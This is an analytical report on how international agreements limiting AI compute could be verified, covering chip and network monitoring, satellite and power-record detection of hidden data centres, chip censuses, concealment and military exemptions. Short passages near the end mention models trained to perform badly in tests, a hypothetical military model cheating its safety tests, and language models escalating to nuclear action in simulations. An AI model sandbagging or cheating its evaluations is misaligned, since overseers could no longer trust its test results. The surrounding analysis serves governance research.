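| Security features in AI chips | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems and suppliers that the parties may not trust |
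| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Analog sensors | Meters estimate total use, and trusted chips rerun declared work | Someone must build the sensors and probably separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
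| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence on their own | Other countries may be unable to verify it |

The three personnel layers need the least preparation, because whistleblowing and interviews require no new technology. Their detection rates are also the hardest to estimate. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on the problems they list. The technical layers may also be less independent than the table suggests, because taps and sensors both send their evidence to trusted clusters for analysis. A flaw in those clusters would affect both.

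*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more ambitious form of monitoring close to the chip. A "guarantee processor" would accompany AI chips and issue verifiable receipts showing what data they processed and how. A verifier could follow the receipts to trace how a finished model was produced, including across many chips. This could help with monitoring reinforcement learning, but the approach depends on new hardware that both sides would have to trust.

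In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose doing the analysis in a neutral data centre that the parties build, secure and inspect together. The operator's site would produce cryptographic fingerprints of its work, using either security features in existing chips or added network hardware. The operator would then send the matching data, encrypted, to the neutral site, where the verifier could run secret tests and receive only the results. Because the tests stay secret, developers would find it harder to prepare a model to pass them.

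The parties could concentrate their security on one shared site, but sensitive data would have to leave the operator's building. Cankaya's auditing racks would keep the data in the building but give the parties more places to guard. Either arrangement would need some form of mutually trusted computing infrastructure, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order".

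Estimates of the time required depend on what they include. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and deploy devices outside the chip in as little as several months, whereas new features inside chips would take several years to spread. They rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort, though they think a few years might be enough. Cankaya offers a design requirement rather than a forecast, which is that the system should take weeks or months to install.

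Cost figures are weaker still. Cankaya and colleagues want monitoring to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. At about $31,000 a chip, MIRI's 2025 figure for an H100, the example data centre's chips would cost around $625 million, so the monitoring would have to cost less than about $62 million, and ideally less than about $6 million. For the tap alone, they expect a demonstration device to cost roughly a small engineering team's wages for a few months. Harack and colleagues say that the network approach still has "many unanswered questions about the difficulty, cost, and time" of deploying it widely. The targets cannot be treated as a budget until someone builds a full prototype and tests it against attacks.

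### What a successful check establishes

If the defence contractor ran a model that labels objects in satellite photographs, and every check succeeded, the verifier would have good evidence on some questions and none on others.

| Claim | Evidence | Can these methods check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The job used no more than the declared computation | Chip-hours, power readings and recomputation | Yes, within the error of the accounts |
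| The contractor ran the declared code and model | Recomputation from recorded inputs | Yes for inference, once the methods mature |
| The developer trained the model on the declared data | A transcript and partial retraining | In principle, but no proven method exists |
| The work has no military purpose | The content of inputs and outputs, at most | No, except in obvious cases |
| Nobody will put the outputs to military use later | None | No |

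The same model can count lorries at a port or at an army base, using the same code and number of operations. Cankaya suggests that software in the auditing racks, including AI models used as inspectors, could read sampled inputs and outputs for signs of a banned use. That might catch a plain request to select targets, but the software would also have to judge ambiguous material and would make mistakes. Even if no human read the samples, this would expose more of the contractor's work to an automated foreign inspector than counting operations does.

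The monitoring does not cover how a model or its outputs are used later. The weather service could train a forecasting model within every limit, and an air force could then use the forecasts to plan a raid. Shavit also acknowledges that copied weights can spread undetected and run on consumer hardware, where none of these checks would apply.

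## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

Taps, sensors and recomputation work only on chips that the verifier knows about. A government could comply with the agreement at its declared data centres while training a prohibited model in an undeclared one, much as Iraq hid its enrichment programme while nuclear inspectors checked its declared material.

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how this risk changes as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. They reason that any set of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under monitoring, and they divide the work into three tasks:

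- keeping monitored chips within the rules;
- tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored site;
- finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

For each task they look for the "enforcement breaking point", the size of facility below which the available methods stop working.

As an agreement covers smaller clusters, the search for undeclared chips is the first part of verification to fail. Smaller sites leave fewer signs, and more ordinary buildings resemble them. If inspectors cannot resolve a doubt about monitored chips, they can have the power cut off, and if new chips are going missing, governments can halt the few factories that make them. Both remedies work whether the agreement covers clusters of 100,000 chips or of 100, although they are drastic. Cutting the power to the example data centre would shut down a chatbot and a weather service. Inspectors have no such last resort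 when searching for undeclared chips, yet the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare concentrate on supervising known ones.

### How size affects detection

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a data centre is the best clue to what is inside. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is suspicious because small buildings rarely have them. In a US survey that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest.

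Smaller sites use more ordinary equipment. The table also shows how long a training run would take at each site, assuming 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings | 3 days | 29 days |
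| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 29 days | 293 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | 293 days | 8 years |

A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but they also photograph only the outside, and a state can close its airspace to them.

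One empirical test supports the 10 MW threshold. It used a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). They do not report how many larger sites the sample contained, or how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres.

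Four misses are weak evidence that the classifier cannot find small sites, because a classifier that could find half of them would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection might start to fail anywhere in that range. Any such test has to use data centres that are already known, so the perfect score above 10 MW measures how well the classifier recognises openly built sites, which may be easier to spot than hidden ones.

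By the same ratio of power to chips, the example data centre would draw about 20 MW, twice the detection line. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* describes a real site of the same size, with 20,000 H100-equivalents, 16 MW of computing equipment and an estimated cost of $0.6 billion. Satellite images of the site show 17 cooling units on the roof of a building whose shell was still under construction. A verifier would very probably notice the example data centre if its owner had built it in the ordinary way.

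*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, and that data centres may be confused with other industrial buildings. Infrared images could rule out some buildings, because a data centre that runs day and night stays within a narrow range of temperatures. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared particularly promising for concealed sites. They also cite as a precedent the IAEA's routine use of satellite images to check what states have told it and to plan inspections. A compute verifier would probably use satellite images in the same way, to decide where to send inspectors.

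The number of sites inspectors would have to visit depends on the size of site they are looking for. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A team that could inspect 200 sites a year would need up to seven years to cover those above 10 MW and up to 150 years to cover those above 0.1 MW. Both counts probably leave out many company-owned and Chinese facilities.

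The 10 MW threshold also depends on heat, not computing speed. Lake Mariner's equipment uses 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so 10 MW would support 12,500 H100-equivalents. As chips become more efficient, an owner can run more computing power while staying below the threshold.

### Power records and other signals

Electricity records provide a separate way to find data centres, whose demand is high and nearly flat, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. A building that looks like a warehouse in satellite images might have the electricity use of a data centre, so combining the records with the images leaves fewer candidates than either alone.

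A flat electrical load is not enough to identify an AI site, however, because aluminium smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals also run continuously. Cryptocurrency mines can also have flat loads, and US officials have identified 137 of them with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. At 1 MW, the candidates include supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses, and at 0.1 MW, an AI site is one of millions of similar customers. Wasil and colleagues also expect that detecting small violations will require more precise energy monitoring.

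Power records are less useful when the suspect is a government, because the verifier needs the utility's cooperation and the violator can avoid the grid by generating its own electricity. Private generation is also becoming more common at commercial data centres, which makes it less suspicious.

Intercepting communications is unlikely to reveal an undeclared data centre, because the heavy traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the building. External traffic, such as downloads of training data, is light and occasional, and an operator can carry the data in on disks instead. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, even when the equipment is underground, but they have to be near the site. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat them as a way to confirm a suspicion, and note that damping the vibrations could prevent detection.

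### Epoch AI's chip census

A verifier can also start from the number of chips manufacturers have sold and try to account for them all. The most detailed public count, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, estimates total sales from manufacturers' revenue, analysts' research and press reports, then divides that total among owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's figures to give a world total of 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch attributes 15.7 million of them to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.12 million have Chinese owners and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Epoch knows much less about where the chips are. It finds data centres through news, satellite images, permits and company documents, and the sites it has located hold about 15% of the total.

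These "chips" are probably H100-equivalents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* cites Epoch for about 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch describes the 15% as a share of the computing power delivered by November 2025. One new chip can equal several H100s, so the number of physical chips could be quite different from the number of H100-equivalents, and inspectors would need both. The latest addition to the census, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026), covers how much computing power five leading developers use, but not where the chips are.

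Even the 15.7 million figure is less certain than "traced" implies, because Epoch infers owners' shares from financial reports and analysts' estimates, not from serial numbers. For example, Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports that five large American companies accounted for around half of NVIDIA's revenue from its main AI chips in 2023–2025, and it estimates each company's share from that figure. If a company with a million chips moved 10,000 of them to an unreported building, the 1% change would be smaller than the margin of error.

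An agreement could improve on this by requiring manufacturers and distributors to hand over their sales records. Baker and colleagues add that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so the suppliers of those components could also help reveal a hidden site. Wasil and colleagues suggest using customs records to track key components, which would show some of the same purchases when the goods cross borders.

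### How large a hidden cluster could be

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

A single undeclared site would almost certainly hold far fewer than a million H100-equivalents. That many would draw about 1,000 MW, a hundred times the detection threshold, and one owner would have had to collect them all. The unaccounted chips are more likely to be spread among many small firms that do not publish their purchases.

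A million may be too low, however, as a limit on everything a state could hide. Epoch tracks who bought the chips, not which building they are in, so a state can hide chips whose owner is known. The Chinese total also leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Most of these were presumably sold first to buyers elsewhere, so they may appear in the census under the wrong owner.

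Adding this range to the 1.12 million gives China between 1.4 and 2.7 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also calls the question unanswered. China has no duty to declare its chips today, so the uncertainty is not evidence of a hidden programme. But if an agreement started now and China declared 1.4 million, an American verifier could not tell from these estimates whether the declaration was complete or omitted 1.3 million, enough for 65 of the example data centres.

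The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tried to estimate how much computing power a determined state could divert for its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to control AI. A reader commenting on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports another of the group's estimates, that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

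The range of 0.1% to 1.4% of today's 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about 20,000 to 280,000, or one to fourteen of the example data centres. The range assumes that the United States carries out the scenario's policies competently. The group calls its modelling a best guess, and its members had different intuitions about it. The estimate is more useful than the million-chip bound because it accounts for what a state would have to do to acquire the chips, but it is still a judgement.

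### Tracking new chips from the factory

If every new chip went straight into a monitored site, inspectors would only have to search for chips made before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could arrange this today because so few companies make advanced processors, high-bandwidth memory and lithography machines. TSMC also dominates packaging, the process that joins a processor to memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron.

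Inspectors would record each chip from fabrication onwards, as in the MIRI draft. They could also check one company's figures against another's. An H100 has five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If the memory makers had shipped five million stacks for H100s and the packaging plants reported 900,000 finished chips, half a million stacks would be missing, enough for another 100,000 H100s. In practice, inspectors would have to allow for defective parts and unsold stock.

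Tracking loses less of its effectiveness than searching does when a violation requires fewer chips, because each chip has its own record. It still becomes less reliable, since a thief could take 100 chips from one lorry but would have to rob many lorries to get 10,000. Secret factories are a more distant concern. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert plant for frontier chips infeasible now because of its size and complexity. If less advanced chips became sufficient for a violation, a secret plant would be easier to build, but it would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

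China's own chip industry is a more immediate difficulty. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, by the German research institute MERICS, reports that Huawei leads the effort to make domestic AI chips and that semiconductors receive more state support than any other part of the AI industry. It judges that these chips do not yet perform as well as NVIDIA's. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concludes that China still cannot make frontier AI chips at the scale, yield or sophistication it wants, largely because of weaknesses in its chipmaking equipment.

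As long as that remains true, records from a handful of foreign companies cover most of the world's AI computing power. As Chinese chip output grows, those records will cover less of it, and inspectors will also need access to Chinese factories. Halting production as a last resort will also depend more on Beijing, because the United States and its allies could stop shipments from TSMC, but only China could stop a Chinese plant. Tracking chipmaking machines as well as chips would help while China still has to import the machines.

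### Deliberate concealment

All the size estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out", although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

An owner could build a data centre underground or disguise it as a type of factory that normally has large cooling equipment. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) argues that undersea sites are less likely than either, mainly because they are hard to maintain and conspicuous during construction. It argues that an ordinary industrial building is the easiest option, since deliveries and staff movements there attract little attention.

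Undeclared chips could also sit inside a declared data centre. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that they could be hidden in secret rooms or in areas that supposedly contain no chips. It proposes a method from nuclear inspection, in which inspectors compare the building with its declared design and search the areas that should be empty. A declared site is an attractive place to hide a small cluster because it already has power and cooling. If the owner of the example data centre added 1,000 chips behind a false wall, the site's electricity use would rise by only about 5%. An inspector with an accurate meter might notice that increase, but an analyst using satellite images would not.

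Human sources depend less on what a building looks like. Suppose each person who knows about a secret site has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If ten people know, the chance that someone reports it is about 10%, and if 100 know, it is 63%. Splitting a project among 50 sites with ten people each makes each building harder to see, but 500 people then know about a site, and the chance that at least one site is reported is 99%. That fits Baker and colleagues' view that whistleblower programmes could work even against a project split among relatively small clusters.

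The 1% is only an illustration, and a real government would try to lower it. It could choose loyal staff, tell most of them the work was legal and punish anyone who talked.

### Rules that cover more than inspectors can find

The MIRI draft covers clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, but satellite images reliably reveal only sites of about 10,000 or more. The draft therefore covers clusters around 600 times smaller than those a foreign verifier could expect to see by satellite.

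The smallest site a search can detect determines how strict a compute limit the search could enforce by itself. A site just under the detection line of 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, which is 120 times the MIRI draft's prohibited total and 12 times the limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The same site would need about eight years to reach the 10^27 FLOP that Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would prohibit, so their limits are much better suited to satellite detection. But a state that concealed 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^27 FLOP in under ten months.

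Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have methods that they do not publish. There is even less research on deliberate concealment. The practical detection threshold could therefore be well below 10,000 for an agency with good informants, or well above it against a state that had prepared for years.

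The study also leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and a low threshold is much easier to enforce at home than abroad. A government that wants to comply can search its own territory using warrants, sales records and electricity bills, so a limit of 16 H100-equivalents could work reasonably well against a company or university trying to evade it. The limit provides far less assurance that the government itself is complying, because a rival cannot freely demand the same records and has to rely on production accounts, informants and sites being large enough to notice.

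The low limit would still help a rival that found undeclared chips. An inspector who found 200 unreported H100s would not have to prove what the chips had been used for, because keeping them undeclared would already be a violation. With a limit of 10,000, the owner could lawfully keep them, and the inspector would have to show that they were part of something larger.

If production tracking works, a violator cannot add to its hidden chips, and those it has will gradually fail. But if better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given run by a factor of three each year, a run that takes 10,000 chips today will take about 1,000 in two years, and the site will need no more cooling than a large supermarket. Verifiers would therefore have to do most of their searching at the start of an agreement, when a violation still needs a conspicuous building.

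## Military and classified computing

Governments would be least willing to open the chips that their armed forces and intelligence agencies own or rent, and those are the chips their rivals would most want to check. An agreement could treat them in four ways:

- cover them like any other chips, whatever their use;
- exempt the military sites that each party declares;
- exempt a counted quota of chips;
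- inspect them, but restrict what the inspectors can see.

In the example data centre, the defence contractor uses about a tenth of the computing, or 2,000 of the 20,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, 2,000 chips could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, in 15 days and a run of 10^25 FLOP in 146 days. A small military tenant could therefore exceed the stricter proposed limits by itself.

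### What nuclear agreements exempt

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The other parties must accept safeguards, according to the preamble to a British agreement with the IAEA published by the UK government (2018). The five have voluntarily opened some civilian plants to inspectors, but their military programmes remain outside safeguards.

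A compute agreement could not easily copy the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's exemption of existing weapons programmes from inspection. The treaty could still be useful with that exemption because its main purpose was to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. An agreement between the United States and China would be meant to restrain the two leading states. If each exempted its own military computing, the agreement would not cover the programmes that most worried the other.

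States without nuclear weapons have a narrower exemption. The IAEA's standard agreement applies safeguards to material in "all peaceful nuclear activities", and the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid non-explosive military uses. VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, explains that a committee of the IAEA's board therefore negotiated paragraph 14, which lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for uses such as submarine reactors. Rauf, a former IAEA official, writes in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2025) that Italy and Germany were instrumental in adding the paragraph, and regards it as a loophole.

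Under paragraph 14, the state must promise not to use the exempt material in explosives and must agree with the agency when safeguards will stop and resume. It must also keep the agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition. The agency has no right to approve the military activity or to receive classified information about it, so inspectors largely have to take the material's purpose on trust.

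### Australia's submarines

Australia may become the first country to use paragraph 14, which is Article 14 of its own safeguards agreement. Under AUKUS, a pact announced in 2021, Britain and the United States are helping it acquire nuclear-powered submarines. The IAEA (2023) reported eleven technical meetings with the three governments between September 2021 and March 2023. The IAEA (2024) reported that in May 2023 its staff visited a naval base that will maintain the submarines and checked design information at the planned construction site.

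The AUKUS partners have made the arrangement a condition of supply. The Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, told the IAEA's board in 2025 that Britain and the United States could transfer nuclear material only once it was in place. The arrangement was still unfinished five years after the announcement, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). In November 2026 no country had concluded such an arrangement, although Brazil and South Korea were also in talks (Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report* covers all three countries).

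Inspectors can measure the fuel before it enters a submarine, but they cannot visit a reactor that spends months at sea, which leaves a gap in their accounting of the material. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine program poses no proliferation concerns* that the agency needs technical ways to confirm that the uranium returns to harbour. Rauf warns of a "loss of continuity of knowledge", meaning that inspectors no longer have an unbroken record of the material's history.

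The gap could be large. A reactor with 200 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched fuel would hold eight IAEA significant quantities. Some of the uranium would also burn up on patrol. To calculate how much should remain, inspectors would need to know how hard the reactor had run, but a navy would want to keep that secret because it shows how the submarine operates.

The AUKUS partners reply that Australia will receive sealed, welded reactors that never need refuelling, so nobody could easily remove the fuel. The UK government's *UK right of reply on behalf of AUKUS partners* (2025) claims that the IAEA will be able to verify non-diversion throughout the submarines' lives. The sealed design is a good reason to expect less risk than Rauf's description suggests, but nobody can judge the claim fully until the parties finish the arrangement. The case shows how hard it is to design an exemption, though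 it is too early to tell from it whether an exemption leads to cheating.

Governments also disagree over who may approve the exemption. According to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*, China told the IAEA's board in November 2026 that all member states should decide how the agency monitors South Korea's submarine fuel. The United States said the agency could negotiate the terms itself. China and the United States, the two governments most likely to negotiate a compute agreement, thus already disagree about the procedure for a military exemption.

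A gap in monitoring records would do more harm with chips than with uranium. Inspectors can recover much of the missing information when a sealed reactor is returned with its fuel inside, but counting 2,000 chips after a year at a military base would not reveal what the chips had computed.

### Covering, exempting or counting the chips

If the agreement covered every chip, as the MIRI draft does, inspectors would measure a contractor's training runs without asking whether the work was military. But a rival could still tell from chip-hours alone when the defence ministry's demand for computing jumped, perhaps before an operation.

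An exemption for declared military sites would protect that information, but its scope would depend heavily on how "military site" is defined. If one military tenant were enough, the party could declare the whole example data centre, and none of its 20,000 chips would be counted any longer. If only dedicated sites qualified, the contractor could move its 2,000 chips to a base, leaving the other 18,000 under inspection.

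Under the narrower exemption, inspectors still could not see who used the base, so the chatbot company could rent time there and train its next model without supervision. To prevent this, the agreement would have to limit the exemption to military work, and someone would have to check compliance at a site closed to inspectors. The EU AI Act's exclusion for exclusively military systems creates less trouble because the Act does not try to limit what armies build.

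A quota would at least put a ceiling on the unseen computing. Each party could keep a set number of chips outside inspection and use them for anything. At 40% utilisation, one H100-equivalent performs this much computation in a year:

989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP

Dividing a training limit by that figure gives the largest quota that could not break the limit within a year.

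| Training limit | Largest quota in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 |

A quota of 800 chips would not cover the contractor in the example, and a large military would presumably ask for many times more. With 100,000 exempt chips, a military could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in three days. A quota therefore suits an agreement with a high limit, such as the 10^27 FLOP in two of the drafts, much better than it suits the MIRI draft. The quota would also have to shrink as training methods improved. If the compute needed for training fell to a third each year, a quota of 8,000 chips would have to fall to about 2,700 after one year, and armed forces would resist giving up chips every year.

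Inspectors could monitor a quota from outside by recording each new chip at the factory, then either following it to a declared facility or counting it against the owner's quota. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, similarly think that supply-chain tracking could verify, without special hardware, a cap on all the computing power in a country's data centres. This approach is plausible for new chips but not yet for old ones, because estimates of China's existing stock differ by up to about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, 16 times the largest quota in the table.

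### Inspection under restricted access

The Chemical Weapons Convention's "managed access" rules govern inspections of secret sites. A host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a selection of buildings that they choose. These precautions need not undermine a chemical inspection, since inspectors can test a sample for a nerve agent without using the site's computers. The same precautions could obstruct a compute inspection, because inspectors need to examine the computers themselves.

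Where inspectors have restricted access to chips, verification would have to rely on automated checks. Under Article VII of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sensitive facilities might have more technical monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security when inspectors enter. The draft notes that the IAEA already uses round-the-clock surveillance and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. It also cites American slaughterhouses, which cannot operate unless government inspectors are present. Slaughterhouses are a weak precedent for a classified cluster because their inspectors work for their own country's government and see no military secrets.

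Aarne and Petrie suggest that a military data centre could have no outside connections and release only short, verifiable statements of compliance. Guarantee processors beside the chips would produce these statements. In the example, the contractor's 2,000 chips could occupy a separate room and issue one statement a month confirming that no training run had passed the limit. The verifier would not learn the model's purpose, its design or the exact amount of computing used.

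Such a statement would cover only the chips fitted with the devices, so the verifier would still have to search for undeclared military clusters.

A military may want to hide where its chips are as well as what they compute. Harack and colleagues propose putting the chips in standard shipping containers. Both sides would inspect the hardware at a shared facility and seal it inside. The owner could then move the container anywhere. Equipment inside would report that nobody had opened it and that its computations followed the rules. The reports would travel through the owner's network to conceal their origin. If contact stopped for longer than an agreed time, the owner would have to bring the container back for inspection.

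The verifier might still find the sealed container. Harack and colleagues describe an attack in which the verifier sets off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and notes exactly when the container's sensors register it. A few such tests from different places would reveal the location. Shielding and less precise sensors could help prevent this. Repairs are also a problem, because replacing a failed chip would mean opening the seal. Harack and colleagues consider the container proposal highly speculative.

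One option is to let containers run only inference, while all major development takes place in large data centres at known locations. A state that abandoned the agreement would then put its development sites at risk of attack, but its rival could not expect to destroy all the computing that state needed to fight. That would reduce the incentive to strike first. The arrangement depends on distinguishing training from inference, which reinforcement learning makes difficult.

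Delayed disclosure is another way to protect secrets. A military could commit to fingerprints of its records immediately and reveal the records to a neutral facility months or years later. Old records would expose less about current operations, but a verifier that learned of a prohibited training run a year late could do little about the finished model.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities so that inspectors don't see secrets unrelated to AI. It describes this as highly feasible within one or two years. Harack and colleagues want governments to start separating the two before any agreement exists. An exemption for military sites would instead give governments a reason to move chips onto bases.

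### Claims about civilian and military models

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Aarne, Petrie and two colleagues suggest that hardware could lock a powerful model so that it runs only on approved chips. If every approved chip were in a known civilian data centre, a government could show that nobody had secretly copied the model into a military system.

This would stop someone from loading the chatbot company's model into a drone or onto a classified network, but an officer could still use the model over the internet, since the weights would never leave the civilian building. In the example data centre, the contractor could send questions to the chatbot from the next room. Preventing remote military use as well would require identifying the chatbot company's customers.

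The other proposal is for armed forces to make verifiable claims about their own training runs, such as that they had avoided certain risky techniques or that a model was too limited to threaten a rival. Records of the run could support a claim about technique, but it would be harder to prove that a model was limited, because a developer can train a model to perform badly in tests and researchers have no reliable way to rule this out.

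Aarne and Petrie see another use for such records. If a state warned a rival that a military model had tried to cheat its safety tests, the rival might dismiss a bare warning as a trick to slow it down, but it would have to take a verified record more seriously. This use seems more politically promising than most of the others, because the state making the claim would want its rival to believe it.

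### Why weapons are harder to check than data centres

Some governments may also want assurance about AI inside weapons, for example that a drone needs human permission to fire. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of such rules even after five years of serious effort, but think rules on data-centre computation could be verifiable by then. Almost any detail of a weapon's design can help an enemy defeat it, so the owner has much more to lose from an inspection than from an inspection of a data centre. The owner can also load different software as soon as the inspectors leave.

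They examine several claims that a state might try to prove.

| Claim | Possible check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cannot fire the weapon | Inspectors examine the hardware | A remote computer could send the command to fire |
| The device is not powerful enough for full autonomy | The owner shows its limits on computing, memory or electricity | The limits could help an enemy design countermeasures |
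| The device carries an approved model | The hardware reports the model's fingerprint | The hardware is speculative, and armies update software often |
| The device followed the rules in use | It records its decisions for later analysis | Human analysts would learn about the force's operations |

Recording the data for the last check needs no speculative technology. But someone would have to either turn the laws of war into tests a computer could apply or let people read the records.

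Aarne and Petrie add that an owner might replace a monitored chip with an unrestricted one when war began. They also doubt that a chip could detect military use. It might not detect that it was flying a drone, much less "whether it is dropping packages or bombs". A data centre is easier to monitor because it stays in one place, and both sides can agree on its boundary and watch what crosses it. An agreement on training compute can avoid most of these problems by applying its rules to the data centre where a weapon's model is trained.

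### Limits on military AI alone

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz propose compute limits for military AI only. They accept that limits on all advanced AI could harm innovation, privacy and competition. Limits on military systems would not restrict civilian developers, and governments already have experience negotiating over weapons.

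The proposal rests on a hypothesis that more compute raises specific risks more predictably in military AI than in AI generally. To test it, Fujimoto and Benz call for experiments on autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. They report no results, so the hypothesis justifies doing this research but not yet choosing a limit.

Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five off-the-shelf language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, act as leaders of imaginary nations. All five escalated conflicts, and most of them sometimes chose violent or nuclear action. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below even the MIRI draft's limit. A simulation cannot show how an army would use a model, but this one suggests that a model need not be very large to give dangerous advice. A limit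 on military training would not have covered any of the five, because all were general-purpose models.

Fujimoto and Benz define military AI as systems that military institutions develop, operate or use. The definition is sensible for studying the risks, but a training limit based on it would be difficult to apply because a model can first meet the definition long after its training ends, when an army buys access to it.

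Armed forces already buy AI models from companies that sell general-purpose models to the public. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) contrasts this movement from civilian to military use with GPS, which began as a military technology and spread to civilians. Most of the notable advances in AI come from commercial developers.

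Suppose the agreement limits military training to 10^24 FLOP, and the chatbot company trains a model for the public with 2 × 10^25. The run is lawful, and a year later a defence ministry buys access to the model. If the limit applies only to models trained for armies, the ministry has lawfully obtained a model trained with 20 times the limit, and it has little reason to train its own. If the limit also applies to purchases, the ministry must do without the best commercial models, and the verifier has to find out about contracts that may be secret.

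A military limit could still restrain specialised models that no company would sell, such as one trained on classified sonar recordings to find submarines. It would do much less to restrain general-purpose models, which need the most compute.

### Which rules depend on military purpose

The possible rules differ in whether an inspector has to decide that a site, a model or a customer is military.

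| Rule | What the verifier must establish | Finding of military purpose or user? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on all large training runs | The size of each run | No |
| The same limit, with restricted access at secret sites | The size of each run, through automated checks | No |
| Quota of exempt chips | How many chips are outside inspection | No, if the party may use them for anything |
| Exemption for military sites | That the work there is military | Yes, unless the party may run anything there |
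| Limit on military training only | Who will use the model | Yes |
| Ban on military use of civilian models | Where the model runs and who is using it | Yes |
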